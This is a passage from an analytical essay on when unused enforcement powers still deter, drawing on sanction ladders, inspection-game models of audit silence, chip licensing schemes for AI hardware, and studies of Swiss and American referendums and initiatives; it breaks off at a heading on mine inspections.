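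Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, made the classic version of this argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Revoking a company's licence is so drastic that a regulator with no other sanction can use it only for extraordinary offences. Firms know this, so they can ignore the regulator on everything else. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a ladder of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid because regulators should use the lower steps most. The steps rise from persuasion to a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and then revocation. The regulator begins by assuming good faith, moves up if the firm defies it and moves back down if the firm cooperates.

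A regulator can credibly threaten to use the lower steps of the ladder because it gives up little by using them. Using them first also makes the top step easier to use. If a regulator revokes the licence of a company that has ignored a warning and two fines, politicians and customers are more likely to accept that the regulator had no alternative. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the extreme sanction because they thought regulators could be gentle on the lower steps when firms knew what lay at the top. The EU's powers over AI models, which range from information requests to recalls, form a rough ladder of this kind.

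But if the first violation brings only a warning, a firm that looks ahead may break the rule once, keep the gain, and comply afterwards. The ladder of sanctions then deters repeat offences but does little to deter first ones. And if managers are convinced that the regulator would never use the top step, only the lower sanctions can deter them.

The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised further objections in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). When a violation could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to go straight to a severe sanction. Returning to milder measures is also difficult, because punishment can sour the relationship on which persuasion depends. And firms may respond less to the regulator than to their own culture or their competitors. The objection about catastrophe is the most serious for AI developers. A warning letter is a reasonable response to an incomplete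 technical document, but it is of little use once a company has published the weights of a dangerous model. For irreversible violations, the regulator needs a way to act before the violation occurs, or a severe sanction that it would use at the first violation.

### The firm must also expect to be left alone

For a threat to work, a firm has to believe both that the holder would carry it out and that complying will spare the firm. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained the second condition in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A man who threatens to shoot if someone takes another step is also promising not to shoot if that person stops. If he seems likely to shoot either way, his victim has no reason to stop.

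We can add the risk of wrongful sanctions to the deterrence condition. In the example where the expected loss from a violation is 20, a firm that violates expects to end up 10 worse off than if it had complied and not been sanctioned. A compliant firm that the holder wrongly sanctions loses 90, since it has no gain to forfeit. If the chance of this is one in nine, a firm expects to lose 10 whether it complies or violates, so the threat no longer deters it. If the chance is higher, violating is the better option.

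So a holder that wants to look tough can defeat its own purpose if it becomes careless about evidence. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find a related conflict between audit designers and the public. An auditor that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsher penalties and fewer checks than a planner who counts that harm. Frequent, accurate audits also let an innocent firm prove that it complied.

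Assurance is especially important when the holder depends on the firm for information. If the holder sanctions a developer that promptly reports an incident as heavily as one that hides it, other developers learn to keep quiet, and the holder detects fewer violations. A lower penalty for firms that report their own incidents can prevent this if they trust the holder to honour it. Firms may not trust the holder if they think it wants to shut them down anyway, for instance because it favours a competitor.

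### Taking the decision out of the holder's hands

A legislature can try to overcome a holder's reluctance with an *automatic trigger*, a rule that imposes the sanction as soon as a specified event occurs. In principle this sets *x* to 1. The US Congress passed such a rule in 1994, requiring the president to sanction any country outside the recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. India still tested several in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. Pakistan then tested and faced the same sanctions. By July Congress had exempted farm exports, which mattered to American wheat growers, and in October it let the president waive many of the remaining measures.

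The trigger worked as written, but it did not stop either country from testing. India may have wanted the bomb more than it feared even certain sanctions, in which case *g* was too large. It could also reasonably have guessed that Congress would relent once Americans started to lose money, because a legislature can change an automatic rule that binds officials.

The trigger also needs to be an event that is easy to recognise. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but somebody has to judge whether an AI model has "inadequate safeguards", and an official who is reluctant to impose the sanction may decide that it does not. That reluctance then lowers *p* instead of *x*. A simple trigger, such as a missed deadline for a safety report, removes much of this discretion, but a firm can meet the deadline with a poor report.

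*Delegation* gives the decision to someone with less to lose. Governments leave interest rates to central banks partly because a politician facing an election might not raise them. A safety agency with no responsibility for trade or economic growth might also order a recall that the government would avoid. The agency would need secure funding and leaders whom ministers can't easily dismiss, or it would soon become as reluctant as the government. It would also need courts to check it, because an agency that loses nothing from a recall may order one too readily.

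Dividing the work also creates a risk that each body will count on the other. In the experiment by Friehe and colleagues, participants who set the penalty while someone else controlled detection chose somewhat lower penalties than those who controlled both. At one penalty level, they also expected more detection than people in sole charge actually chose. The difference in penalties was only marginally significant and disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics, so it is weak evidence at best.

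A holder can also build a *reputation* by punishing small violations, where it has little to lose by acting, so that firms expect it to punish large ones. Game theorists analysed this in the early 1980s using the example of a chain store that fights its first few competitors to deter the rest. This works because the competitors are unsure whether the store prefers to fight or is only pretending. A store that is only pretending still has to fight, and loses money by doing so.

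A small fine for late paperwork is easy to impose, even for a regulator that would never order a recall. Managers can infer from it that the regulator checks filings, but not that it would order a recall. To convince them that it would, the regulator has to do something that an unwilling one would avoid, such as fining a popular company despite a minister's objections. It is harder to determine what firms learn when the regulator does nothing.

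### Approvals that lapse unless renewed

A legislature can also change what happens when the holder does nothing. If a firm's approval to operate expires every few months, the firm must stop unless the holder renews it. The firm then has a strong reason to give the holder whatever information the renewal requires. If a violation comes to light halfway through the period, the holder can let the approval expire instead of starting a long legal procedure.

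An approval that lapses unless the holder renews it helps most when the holder is slow, short of staff or deadlocked, and less when the holder fears the consequences of acting. If hospitals rely on a model, letting its approval lapse would hurt them as much as a recall, and everybody would know who was responsible. A frightened regulator would renew the approval each time, and renewal could become a formality. An overworked regulator might fail to renew in time and stop a firm that has done nothing wrong, which is the failure of assurance that Schelling warned about.

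Some proposals would build such approvals into AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine chips with an added security processor that can prove how the chip has been used and limit what it does next. Such a chip could require an operating licence, a digitally signed authorisation that its owner would have to renew before it expired. The chip would not run without a valid licence, so to stop a developer that had broken an agreement, the licensing body would only have to withhold the next renewal.

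The threat is credible only if developers can't get around it. They might tamper with the processor, or build a data centre with unlicensed chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest, among many other safeguards, that inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices, the chance would be only about 10 percent, and smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take just one device.

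Whoever controls the licences could also abuse them. A government could withhold them to cripple a rival's economy, or threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one group of countries designed the security processors for another, it could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips unexpectedly. They consider giving each device two processors, one from each side, and the device might lock whenever the processors' outputs disagree. This would make a hidden flaw harder to exploit, but if a licence needed approval through both processors, either side could stop the other's chips by withholding its approval.

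Other proposed safeguards include requiring several approvers to agree on changes to the rules, and having a baseline set of rules to fall back on. A fallback that kept chips running after a licence expired would protect the chips' owners from blackmail. It would also let a developer that had broken the agreement keep running its chips, within the limits of the baseline rules, while the licensing body decided what to do.

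## What does a long silence teach the firm?

The firms in the inspection game know how often the inspector audits, but a real firm has to estimate this, partly from whether auditors have come. If nobody comes for years, its managers may conclude that the regulator doesn't want to audit, or that it can't because it lacks staff or access to the documents.

Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models the second possibility. A firm and an inspector interact repeatedly, each unsure which kind the other is. The firm may be committed to compliance, for instance by its own internal rules, or it may be strategic and violate whenever it benefits from doing so. The inspector may be *functioning* or *constrained*. A functioning inspector chooses between low and high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely but not certain. A constrained inspector cannot choose and audits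 only at a low, fixed rate.

In each period, both sides see one of three outcomes: no audit, a clean audit or a detected violation. A *clean audit* is one that found no violation. It does not prove that the firm complied, because auditors can miss violations. A detected violation ends the relationship, as when a regulator expels a firm from the market.

The main results rely on the assumption that a constrained inspector audits less often than a functioning inspector who makes little effort. A missed audit is then always evidence that the inspector is constrained, however much effort the firm thinks a functioning one would have made. If low effort made a functioning inspector audit less often than a constrained one, a missed audit could instead be evidence that the inspector is functioning, and the results would not apply.

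### Three missed audits

The firm's learning is easier to follow in a simpler example that is not Lukyanov's. The firm is strategic and looks only one period ahead. The gain, the penalty and the accuracy of audits are the same as in the inspection game, so the firm complies only if it thinks the chance of an audit is at least 20 percent.

A functioning inspector audits 30 percent of the time and a constrained one 5 percent. The firm initially believes there is a 25 percent chance that its inspector is constrained. It expects an audit with probability 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 24 percent, so it complies.

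Among 1,000 such firms, 750 would have functioning inspectors and 250 would have constrained ones. After one period, 525 of the first group and about 238 of the second would have seen no audit. A firm that has seen no audit can therefore put the probability that its inspector is constrained at 238/763, or 31 percent. Each further period without an audit shifts the odds in the same way.

| Missed audits in a row | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit | The firm |
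|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 23.8% | complies |
| 1 | 31% | 22.2% | complies |
| 2 | 38% | 20.5% | complies |
| 3 | 45% | 18.6% | violates |
| 6 | 68% | 13.1% | violates |

After three periods, about 471 of the 1,000 firms have never seen an auditor, and all of them start to violate. More than half of them, about 257, have a functioning inspector that happened not to audit them. Their managers still drew the right conclusion from what they saw.

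Firms learn faster if they can watch one another. Suppose five developers share one inspector, which is equally likely to audit each of them. If it audits none of them in the first period, they assign a 61 percent probability to "constrained" and expect an audit only 15 percent of the time, so all five then violate. If it audits one and finds nothing, they expect an audit 26 percent of the time, and all five comply. A single visible audit could therefore matter a great deal in an industry as small as frontier AI.

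### Why more effort may not restore deterrence

In the inspection game, widespread violation corrects itself because it gives the inspector a reason to audit more. Lukyanov shows how this correction can fail. A functioning inspector responds to violations with maximum effort, but the firm has already accounted for that. If 30 percent is the most a functioning inspector can achieve, the firm in the example still expects only 13 percent after six missed audits.

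Lukyanov calls this a *capacity trap*. Every strategic firm breaks the rules, every functioning inspector tries its hardest, and the expected rate of auditing is still too low to deter. The firm has become more convinced that it faces the worse kind of inspector, though neither kind has become less capable. Silence has lowered *p*, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition.

A single missed audit can end deterrence if the firm already doubted that the inspector could function. In a two-period example from Lukyanov, the firm starts out believing there is a 72 percent chance that the inspector is constrained. A functioning inspector at full effort audits 98 percent of the time, and a constrained one 2 percent. A strategic firm violates about 48 percent of the time in the first period. In the second, it violates 17 percent of the time after a clean audit and always after a missed one.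 The missed audit lowers the firm's estimate of the chance of an audit from 20 to 13 percent, even though a functioning inspector then raises its effort to the maximum. The chance of an undetected violation in the second period is 12 percent after a clean audit and 83 percent after a missed one.

Lukyanov also proves more generally that, under certain conditions on costs and penalties, a long enough unbroken run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium, provided that the inspector is not already too confident that the firm is honest. In one example seven missed audits are enough, but both sides in that example value a payoff in the next period at half of one today. A more patient firm needs stronger evidence before it takes the risk, because detection would end all its future profits and it values those profits more.

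For patient players, Lukyanov's guarantee takes effect very late. It requires 575 missed audits if a payoff in the next period is worth 90 percent of one today, and 9,892 if it is worth 99 percent. With one possible audit a month, 9,892 would take more than 800 years. A firm might well violate much sooner, since these are only the points at which the proof rules out compliance. The theorem also doesn't show that such a long silence is likely. In the case with 575 missed audits, it guarantees only that the probability is at least about 4.5 in a million. The model is therefore better evidence that silence can weaken deterrence than of how long this takes.

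### What a clean audit changes

In the simpler example, a functioning inspector is six times as likely to audit as a constrained one. One clean audit therefore reduces the odds of a constrained inspector to a sixth of what they were, while a missed audit raises them by only about 36 percent. After six missed audits, a single clean one brings the firm's expectation back to just under 24 percent, almost where it started. If the clean audit comes after three missed ones, the expectation rises to 27 percent, and the firm violates again only after another six missed audits.

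An audit that finds nothing still reminds the firm that the inspector can reach it, because a constrained inspector would probably not have managed to carry out the audit. In the inspection game, the 210 audits that found nothing reminded every firm of this. A finance ministry that looks only at violations caught will miss this benefit.

In Lukyanov's model, a clean audit also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which gives the inspector less reason to make an effort. Clean audits can therefore end the conditions that guarantee a trap without ensuring that the firm complies. If the audit changed only the firm's doubts about capacity, another long silence can bring the trap back.

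The firm and the inspector both know which audits took place, but outsiders often don't. A public list of penalties looks the same whether the regulator carried out fifty clean audits or none. Knowing that a firm has operated for years without a penalty doesn't help much either, because dishonest firms that are rarely inspected survive along with honest ones. Lukyanov finds that among the surviving strategic firms, the share with constrained inspectors grows while the conditions for the trap last. Yet strategic firms with constrained inspectors can still shrink as a share of all survivors, because honest firms accumulate too. In one example, the share of all survivors that are strategic firms with constrained inspectors falls from 78.4 to 77.6 percent over a period.

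### A higher minimum or a higher maximum?

A legislature with money for more audits can spend it on improving either the functioning inspector or the constrained one. Suppose a reform raises the constrained inspector's audit rate from 5 to 14 percent and lowers the functioning inspector's from 30 to 27 percent. At the start, the firm still expects an audit about 24 percent of the time, but it now violates after eight missed audits instead of three.

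The higher minimum helps partly because the worst case is less bad, and partly because the firm learns less from a missed audit when the two kinds of inspector behave more alike. If the minimum is above 20 percent, the firm in the example never violates, because it expects to lose more than it gains even if it is certain its inspector is constrained.

Lukyanov reaches a similar result with the average audit rate held fixed. As long as a functioning inspector keeps making its maximum effort, raising the minimum rate and lowering the maximum makes firms expect more auditing after any number of missed audits. In one comparison, firms initially expect a 25 percent audit rate under both systems, but the minimum and maximum are 10 and 70 percent under the first and 20 and 40 percent under the second. After one missed audit, firms expect 16 percent under the first and 24 percent under the second.

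In an example where the higher minimum helps, Lukyanov calculates that it reduces total expected losses from violations and audits over two periods by less than 0.2 percent. The higher minimum helps only if undetected violations do enough harm compared with the cost of audits and of ending the relationship. Otherwise it can increase losses. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that raising the minimum costs more than raising the maximum.

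A statutory minimum would make audits harder to cancel and limit how pessimistic firms could become during a silence. But if the constrained inspector lacks staff, a legal duty to audit 14 percent of the time will not raise its rate above 5 percent. Lukyanov suggests shared administrative support as one way to help.

### The memory of a conviction

Silence has a different effect if firms know the regulator could inspect and are unsure only whether it is currently doing so. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, study a regulator that has to pay a start-up cost whenever it resumes inspections after a pause, such as the cost of hiring specialists or researching an unfamiliar industry. For example, when the FTC began pursuing large companies over privacy in the late 2000s, it had to set up a forensics laboratory and hire new experts.

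In their main model, a different firm decides whether to offend in each period, and firms can see past convictions but not inspections. A conviction proves that the regulator was inspecting in that period. Firms infer that it is probably still inspecting, because stopping would mean paying the start-up cost again later. Fewer of them offend for a while, which is the *residual deterrence* of the title. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it less likely that the regulator is still inspecting, and offending gradually returns to its earlier level.

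It then stops rising, however long the silence lasts. If firms thought inspections even less likely, more of them would offend, and it would be worth the regulator's while to inspect again. Firms know this, so some continue to comply. In Lukyanov's model, a constrained inspector cannot respond this way, so the inspection rate the firm expects can keep falling until it is close to the constrained inspector's own rate. A long silence therefore does more damage when firms doubt that the regulator is able to inspect than when they doubt only that it is currently inspecting.

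There is some evidence that a penalty deters firms other than the one that pays it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that an additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a US state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant, which they attribute to the regulator's improved reputation. This supports the idea that firms learn from one another's penalties, but it concerns a power that regulators had used.

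The explanation for such effects is less certain. People may give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study of the British army in the First World War, which found that executing deserters modestly reduced desertion even though a recent execution did not make the next one more likely. They think a police crackdown in the Georgetown area fits their own theory better. Arrests and fines rose sharply during its six months, so people who thought the risk had increased were right, and many still thought so at least a month after the crackdown ended.

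A long period of good behaviour after a conviction does not necessarily show that the regulator is effective. In the model, higher start-up costs make residual deterrence last longer, because firms expect the regulator to avoid stopping and starting. But higher costs also make the regulator slower to begin inspecting, so more firms offend once deterrence has worn off. Dilmé and Garrett show that, when inspections can be frequent, lower start-up costs reduce average offending in the long run.

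They also find, again when inspections are frequent, that publishing every inspection increases offending compared with publishing only convictions, because more firms offend once they can see that the regulator has stopped inspecting. This complicates the case for publicising clean audits. Publication reassures firms about a regulator that audits regularly, but it also reveals any long gaps between audits. A guaranteed minimum rate of audits would reduce that risk.

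### When undetected violations grow

A firm can also learn from its own violations. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) models a manager who manipulates a company's earnings and doesn't know how good the monitor is. Each time the monitor fails to detect the fraud, the manager thinks less of the monitor and becomes bolder, so the frauds grow steeply. The model is meant to explain why very large frauds make up a surprisingly high share of detected frauds in data on misstated accounts.

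As Lukyanov notes, more intensive detection in this model can help the manager discover sooner that a monitor is ineffective. In the simpler example, a good monitor catches a fraud in 30 percent of years and a bad one in 5 percent, and the manager initially sees a 25 percent chance that the monitor is bad. After three undetected years, the manager expects a 19 percent chance of detection in the fourth. If a good monitor instead catches fraud in 60 percent of years, three undetected years are much stronger evidence of a bad one, and the manager expects only a 15 percent chance.

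The better monitor is still worth having, because it would catch 94 percent of frauds within those three years. But the few managers who escape it have more reason to feel safe than those who escape a mediocre one. A regulator that advertises how much it can detect risks giving a firm similar reassurance if it then misses something the firm knows about.

### A right that nobody has ever used

Lukyanov's model suggests that what a firm learns from a right never being used depends on how many times it might have expected an audit. The European Commission's power to test AI models was four months old in December 2026, so a developer that expected a test once or twice a year at most had learnt little from not being tested. Five years without a test would be much stronger evidence that the Commission lacked the capacity to run one.

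If developers believe that even a well-staffed Commission would test models only after a serious incident, they learn nothing about its capacity from a year with no incidents and no tests. They would learn much more from what it did after an incident. An emergency power can therefore go unused for a long time without losing credibility, until an emergency occurs.

In Dilmé and Garrett's main model, a regulator that has never won a conviction deters some firms, but fewer than it would after its first success. Further silence doesn't reduce that number. If the regulator instead cares only about preventing offences and gets nothing from a conviction itself, one possible outcome is a "crime wave", in which every firm offends and the regulator never inspects because firms would ignore a conviction. If the same regulator values the future enough, residual deterrence after each conviction is also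 possible. The theory alone does not determine which outcome will occur.

In the account by Cheynel and colleagues, what a firm learns from a long silence depends on its own conduct. A developer that has always complied has never tested the monitor, so it learns nothing from not being caught. A developer that has broken the rules for years without consequences has learnt a good deal about the monitor, and its next violation may be larger. Two companies under the same unused right could therefore reach very different conclusions about it.

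A holder could maintain its reputation for detection by auditing regularly, without using its power to punish. But in Lukyanov's model punishment follows automatically from detection, so audits only need to show that the inspector is able to audit. A developer could pass many audits without learning whether the Commission would order a recall.

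## Do popular vetoes restrain legislators when no vote is called?

Few regulators hold a recall power over AI models, so researchers have little to compare. Popular vetoes are easier to study because Swiss cantons and American states have many versions of them, and some states have none. Here the electorate holds the right, which might restrain a government or legislature that wants a law most voters oppose.

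In Switzerland, an *optional referendum* lets citizens challenge a law that parliament has passed. Under the federal rules described in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers* (Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues, 2026), opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, voters accept or reject the law. Citizens who want a law that parliament hasn't passed can use an *initiative* to propose a constitutional change, which requires 100,000 signatures within 18 months.

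Both can have a *direct effect*, when a vote changes the law, and an *indirect effect*, when politicians change their plans to avoid a vote. Hug (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Initiatives*, suspects that the indirect effect is larger, because most initiatives fail. Between 1891 and 1994, Swiss voters accepted only 12 of the 116 national initiatives on the ballot. But a low success rate could also mean that initiatives have little effect of either kind. The count also omits the successes that sometimes occur when sponsors withdraw an initiative after parliament makes a counterproposal.

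### When is a referendum worth calling?

*The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2016) models a government deciding whether to introduce a law, such as a smoking ban. If it does, the voters either accept the law or call a referendum. Let *v* be the law's support among voters, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Let *c* be the cost of collecting signatures and campaigning, measured on the same scale.

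If the law stands, the voters lose 1 − *v*. If they strike it down, they lose *v*, because some of them wanted the law, and they also pay *c*. They call a referendum if

*v* + *c* ≤ 1 − *v*, or in other words if *v* ≤ (1 − *c*)/2.

Voters challenge a law only if its support is at or below 32.5 percent when *c* is 0.35, or 25 percent when *c* is 0.5. The table uses the lower value of *c*, 0.35.

| Support for the law | Voters' loss if it stands | Voters' loss if they strike it down | Referendum? |
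|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.55 | yes |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.65 | yes |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.75 | no |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.80 | no |

The veto therefore does not protect a narrow majority that opposes a law. If 45 percent of voters support the law, striking it down would gain voters only 0.10 on balance but cost them 0.35, so the government can safely pass it.

Initiatives leave a similar gap, because voters launch one only if support for the missing law is at least (1 + *c*)/2, which is 67.5 percent at the lower value of *c*. A government can therefore refuse to pass a law that 60 percent of voters want, just as it can pass one that 60 percent oppose.

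The government also has to guess how much support a law has. Leemann and Wasserfallen set *c* to 0.5 and simulate a government that strongly favours a law. If fewer than about 20 percent of voters support the law, the outcome always matches the majority's wishes. Above that level, a match becomes less likely as support rises, and when support is between 40 and 50 percent, the government always gets its way.

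The deterrence condition helps to explain why a government might risk a referendum. Laws are public, so *p* is close to 1, and the government mainly has to estimate *x*, the chance that voters call a referendum. If voters veto the law, the government loses little beyond the law itself. Suppose the government values the law at 4, a campaign would add a loss of 1, and it would certainly lose the vote. Its total loss *S* is then 5, and it will pass the law unless it puts the chance of a referendum above 80 percent. If defeat would also mean a loss of prestige worth 5, *S* is 10 and the threshold falls to 40 percent.

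The model assumes that voters call only referendums they will win, so a government is certain to lose any referendum that is called. A government that can foresee this avoids provoking referendums, so the model predicts that none will occur. Leemann and Wasserfallen concede that referendums do take place and that governments win some of them.

### A test in the Swiss cantons

All Swiss cantons let citizens call votes, but some make it much harder than others. Leemann and Wasserfallen scored the 26 cantons with an existing index, which is based on factors such as how many signatures each canton requires and how long citizens have to collect them. They chose ten controversial policies that a canton either had or lacked at the end of 2012, including smoking bans and voting rights for foreigners.

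The study surveyed 1,507 people across the country to find out what voters wanted. Some cantons had very few respondents, so the study used *multilevel regression and poststratification*. It divided voters into 192 types by gender, age, education and kind of neighbourhood. A statistical model estimated how likely each type was to support a policy in each canton, drawing partly on the answers of similar people elsewhere. The study then weighted these estimates by each type's share of the canton's voters. It estimated the governments' views in much the same way from a survey of 431 cantonal politicians, weighting each party by its strength in the canton's government.

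They measured whether a canton's policy matched the wishes of most of its voters, and estimated how much higher the probability of a match was where calling a vote is easy than where it is very hard. When the government and the voters were on opposite sides and their support for the policy differed by 10 percentage points, the probability was 40.7 points higher. When they were on the same side, it was 16.8 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval that just included zero. The effect therefore appears to grow with the disagreement, as the model predicts, but the size of that growth is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 43 points.

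Whether citizens had voted on the policy in the previous three years made no detectable difference. The same was true when Leemann and Wasserfallen looked back five years or more. This fairly directly supports the idea that politicians respond to the possibility of a vote even when nobody calls one.

The study also avoids a problem with Weingast and Moran's work on the Federal Trade Commission, where the agency and its overseers may have already agreed. Leemann and Wasserfallen measured the politicians' own views, and the effect was clearest where those views differed from the voters'. But the surveys recorded opinions in 2012 and 2013, and earlier governments with different opinions may have passed some of the laws.

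Cantons with strong popular rights may also differ in other ways, so the researchers predicted each canton's present rules from its rules in the late 19th century and got similar results. Policies in 2012 can't have influenced institutions in the 1890s, so these results can't have arisen because well-matched policies led cantons to adopt easier rules. But a lasting difference in political culture could still explain them. A canton that gave its citizens strong rights early on may have had attentive politicians ever since, with or without the threat of a vote.

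### The dispute over American initiatives

American states offer a sharper contrast, since fewer than half allowed initiatives when these studies appeared. *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (Gerber, 1996) predicted that legislators in initiative states would pass laws closer to the preference of the *median voter*, who has half the electorate on either side. In Gerber's model, as in the Swiss one, the legislature anticipates votes, so they never take place.

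Gerber's evidence came from laws on a few issues where states face something close to a yes-or-no choice. According to Hug, Gerber found that laws on the death penalty and on parental consent for teenage abortions reflected voters' preferences more closely in states that allow ballot initiatives.

According to Wikisum's *Gerber*, a set of student notes on the article, she also found that parental consent laws were less likely where an initiative needed more signatures. That fits the idea that a vote is a weaker threat when it is harder to call. Her survey samples had 55 to 107 people per state, according to the notes, so her estimates of opinion in each state were rough.

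Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin disagreed in an article published the same year, *Gun Behind the Door?* They examined a wider range of policies and compared them with a general measure of how liberal or conservative each state's citizens were. They concluded that having an initiative "has very little effect on the correspondence of public policy with public opinion", in a passage quoted by Helfer, Wäspi and Varone (2021), in *Does Direct Democracy Enhance Politicians’ Perceptions of Constituents’ Opinions?*

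Hug (2010), in *Policy consequences of direct legislation theory, empirical models and evidence*, replied that tests like theirs could not detect the effect the theory predicts. If voters want to spend 2 million dollars on a school and the legislature wants to spend 1 million, the threat of an initiative should raise spending. If the legislature wants to spend 10 million, the threat should lower it. A study that only compares spending in states with and without initiatives will average the two cases and may find no effect, even if the threat works in both.

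Lascher and his colleagues had tested whether policy becomes more liberal at a steeper rate, as public opinion does, in states that allow initiatives. But a steeper relationship doesn't always mean that policy is closer to what voters want. If legislators were more liberal than their voters in liberal states and more conservative than their voters in conservative states, an effective initiative would pull both groups towards their voters and make the relationship flatter.

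Hug's alternative allows for voters in some states wanting more of a policy than they get and voters in others wanting less. It estimates whether policy is closer to opinion in initiative states. He applied it to seven of the policies in the critics' data, which covered 47 states.

In initiative states, policy was closer to what voters wanted on four issues than it was in other states. The difference was statistically significant for school spending and gambling, significant by a looser standard for Medicaid (the public health programme for people on low incomes), and not significant for welfare payments to families. But on criminal justice, policy in initiative states was significantly further from what voters wanted.

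Hug suspects that the criminal justice result reflects a poor measure of opinion, because general ideology predicts that policy badly. He may be right, but the other results also depend on that measure. In his own simulations, the method was unreliable in samples of a few hundred or fewer, although he found it more stable on the real data once he tried different starting values. His criticism of the earlier test is convincing, so the failure to find a general effect is weak evidence against one, but his re-analysis is only modest evidence in favour.

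### Can politicians tell when voters would object?

Legislators who follow voters' wishes when no vote is called may not be doing so out of fear of one. The economist Matsusaka, who could not trace the policy differences he was studying to measures on the ballot, names two ways initiatives can influence legislators indirectly. Legislators may want to deter a challenge, or they may learn from election returns what the public wants. If they are only learning, the initiative informs them, as an opinion poll would, but does not deter them.

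Helfer and her colleagues asked 97 members of the Swiss federal parliament what share of people in their cantons agreed with proposals such as raising the pension age to 67. They then compared the answers with a survey of 4,677 citizens.

The members' estimates were off by an average of 27 percentage points on proposals without a recent popular vote, and by 19 points where there had been a vote in the previous six years. Random guesses would be off by about 25 points if opinion were evenly divided. Topics that reach the ballot may also get more publicity, so the votes may not account for the whole improvement.

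When members disagreed with most people in their canton, their estimates were about 11 points less accurate. Helfer and colleagues connect this with a tendency to project one's own opinions onto others. It fits awkwardly with Leemann and Wasserfallen's finding that popular rights had the largest effect when politicians and voters disagreed.

Both findings can be right. Leemann and Wasserfallen studied cantonal governments, which can consult parties and associations before they propose a law. A government can also tell that a law would probably lose a referendum without knowing whether 20 or 30 percent of voters support it. It could easily misjudge a law with 45 percent support, but in the model, voters have no reason to challenge such a law.

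The survey suggests that popular vetoes would work less well if nobody ever called a vote. Politicians learn something from each vote about what voters will tolerate, including on questions where they might otherwise assume the public agrees with them. If votes stopped, they would have to rely more on polls, lobbyists and their own guesses.

Politicians can also change voters' minds. Kläy and colleagues studied 263 Swiss national votes between 1996 and 2026. They compared cantons where a supporter of a later ballot proposal narrowly beat an opponent of it for a seat in parliament with cantons where the opponent narrowly won. These cantons should otherwise be similar, since chance plays a large part in very close elections. The yes share was about 8.7 points higher in cantons where the supporter won, and the effect was strongest where voters had little other information.

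That is a surprisingly large effect for one politician, and it applies only to close races. It shrank from about 21 points to 6 as Kläy and colleagues included less close elections. They also had to infer losing candidates' views from their parties' positions. Still, if politicians can move even a few percent of voters, a law that starts with 45 percent support may survive a referendum. Opponents in parliament can sway voters too, so a government gains most from campaigning when the political parties largely agree.

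### Who collects the signatures?

The Swiss model treats the voters as a single person who decides whether a referendum is worth calling. In practice somebody has to organise the petition, and most people who dislike a law would rather leave that to others. Leemann and Wasserfallen assume that an organised group will do the work whenever a majority disagrees with the government.

A government can ignore even a large majority if no group is willing to gather the signatures for a vote. But a trade association that stands to lose a great deal from a law may pay for the signatures even when 45 percent of voters support the law and it would be safe from challenge under the model. The narrow majority against the law is then better protected than the formula implies, though only because its interests happen to coincide with the association's.

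Swiss politicians appear to plan for a possible referendum when they make laws. Helfer and colleagues describe the optional referendum as a "Sword of Damocles" over lawmaking. To avoid a later defeat, the government and parliament negotiate with every group that has the resources to collect the signatures for a referendum, and try to settle conflicts before they pass a law. This bargaining is an indirect effect of the referendum, but the negotiators represent organisations, whose members may want something different from the average voter.

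In his 2001 paper, Hug models a government, a median voter and an opposition group that can launch an initiative. If the group wants almost the same policy as the government, the government does what it likes, whatever the voters think. If their preferences are further apart, the government may offer a compromise, but it is much less willing to if it would lose little from a campaign.

The threat of a vote can even make voters worse off. Hug describes a theoretical case in which a legislature wants to do what voters want but doesn't know what that is. It may make concessions to an extreme group to keep a measure off the ballot, although the voters would have preferred the original policy.

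Some American states require sponsors to take their proposal to the legislature before it can go on the ballot, which gives legislators a specific demand to respond to. In Hug's model, policy follows what voters want less closely under this arrangement, because sponsors know more about public opinion than the government does and reveal only what suits their purposes. His evidence from state policies on affirmative action is tentative.

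### Decisions that voters can see in time

Detection is a minor problem in all these studies because a legislature has to publish its laws. Swiss citizens receive the full text of a proposal before they vote, along with arguments from both sides, and they can look up how each member of parliament voted. In the votes that Kläy and colleagues studied, the popular vote came an average of 256 days after parliament's decision.

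The 100-day signature period also gives opponents a chance to act before an ordinary law takes effect. An AI developer, by contrast, does not have to notify the public before it starts using a new model internally.

Voters have less control once a law has passed. Leemann and Wasserfallen point out that politicians can still depart from voters' wishes when they implement it. A government that fears a referendum might therefore propose a vague law and settle the contentious details later in regulations, which attract less attention.

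Switzerland also allows urgent laws, which voters may be able to challenge only after they take effect. A successful referendum can then end the law, but it can't undo everything the government has already done under it.

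## What happened to inspection and closure powers left unused in other fields?

When nobody calls a referendum, researchers can only estimate whether legislators would have passed something unpopular without the threat of one. Three other powers also went unused for years, but records of the violations exist. Mine inspectors in the United States recorded violations, investigators documented gas attacks in Syria, and the EU's statistical office published its members' budget deficits. These records make it easier to see why those who held the powers did not use them.

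### The power to order miners out

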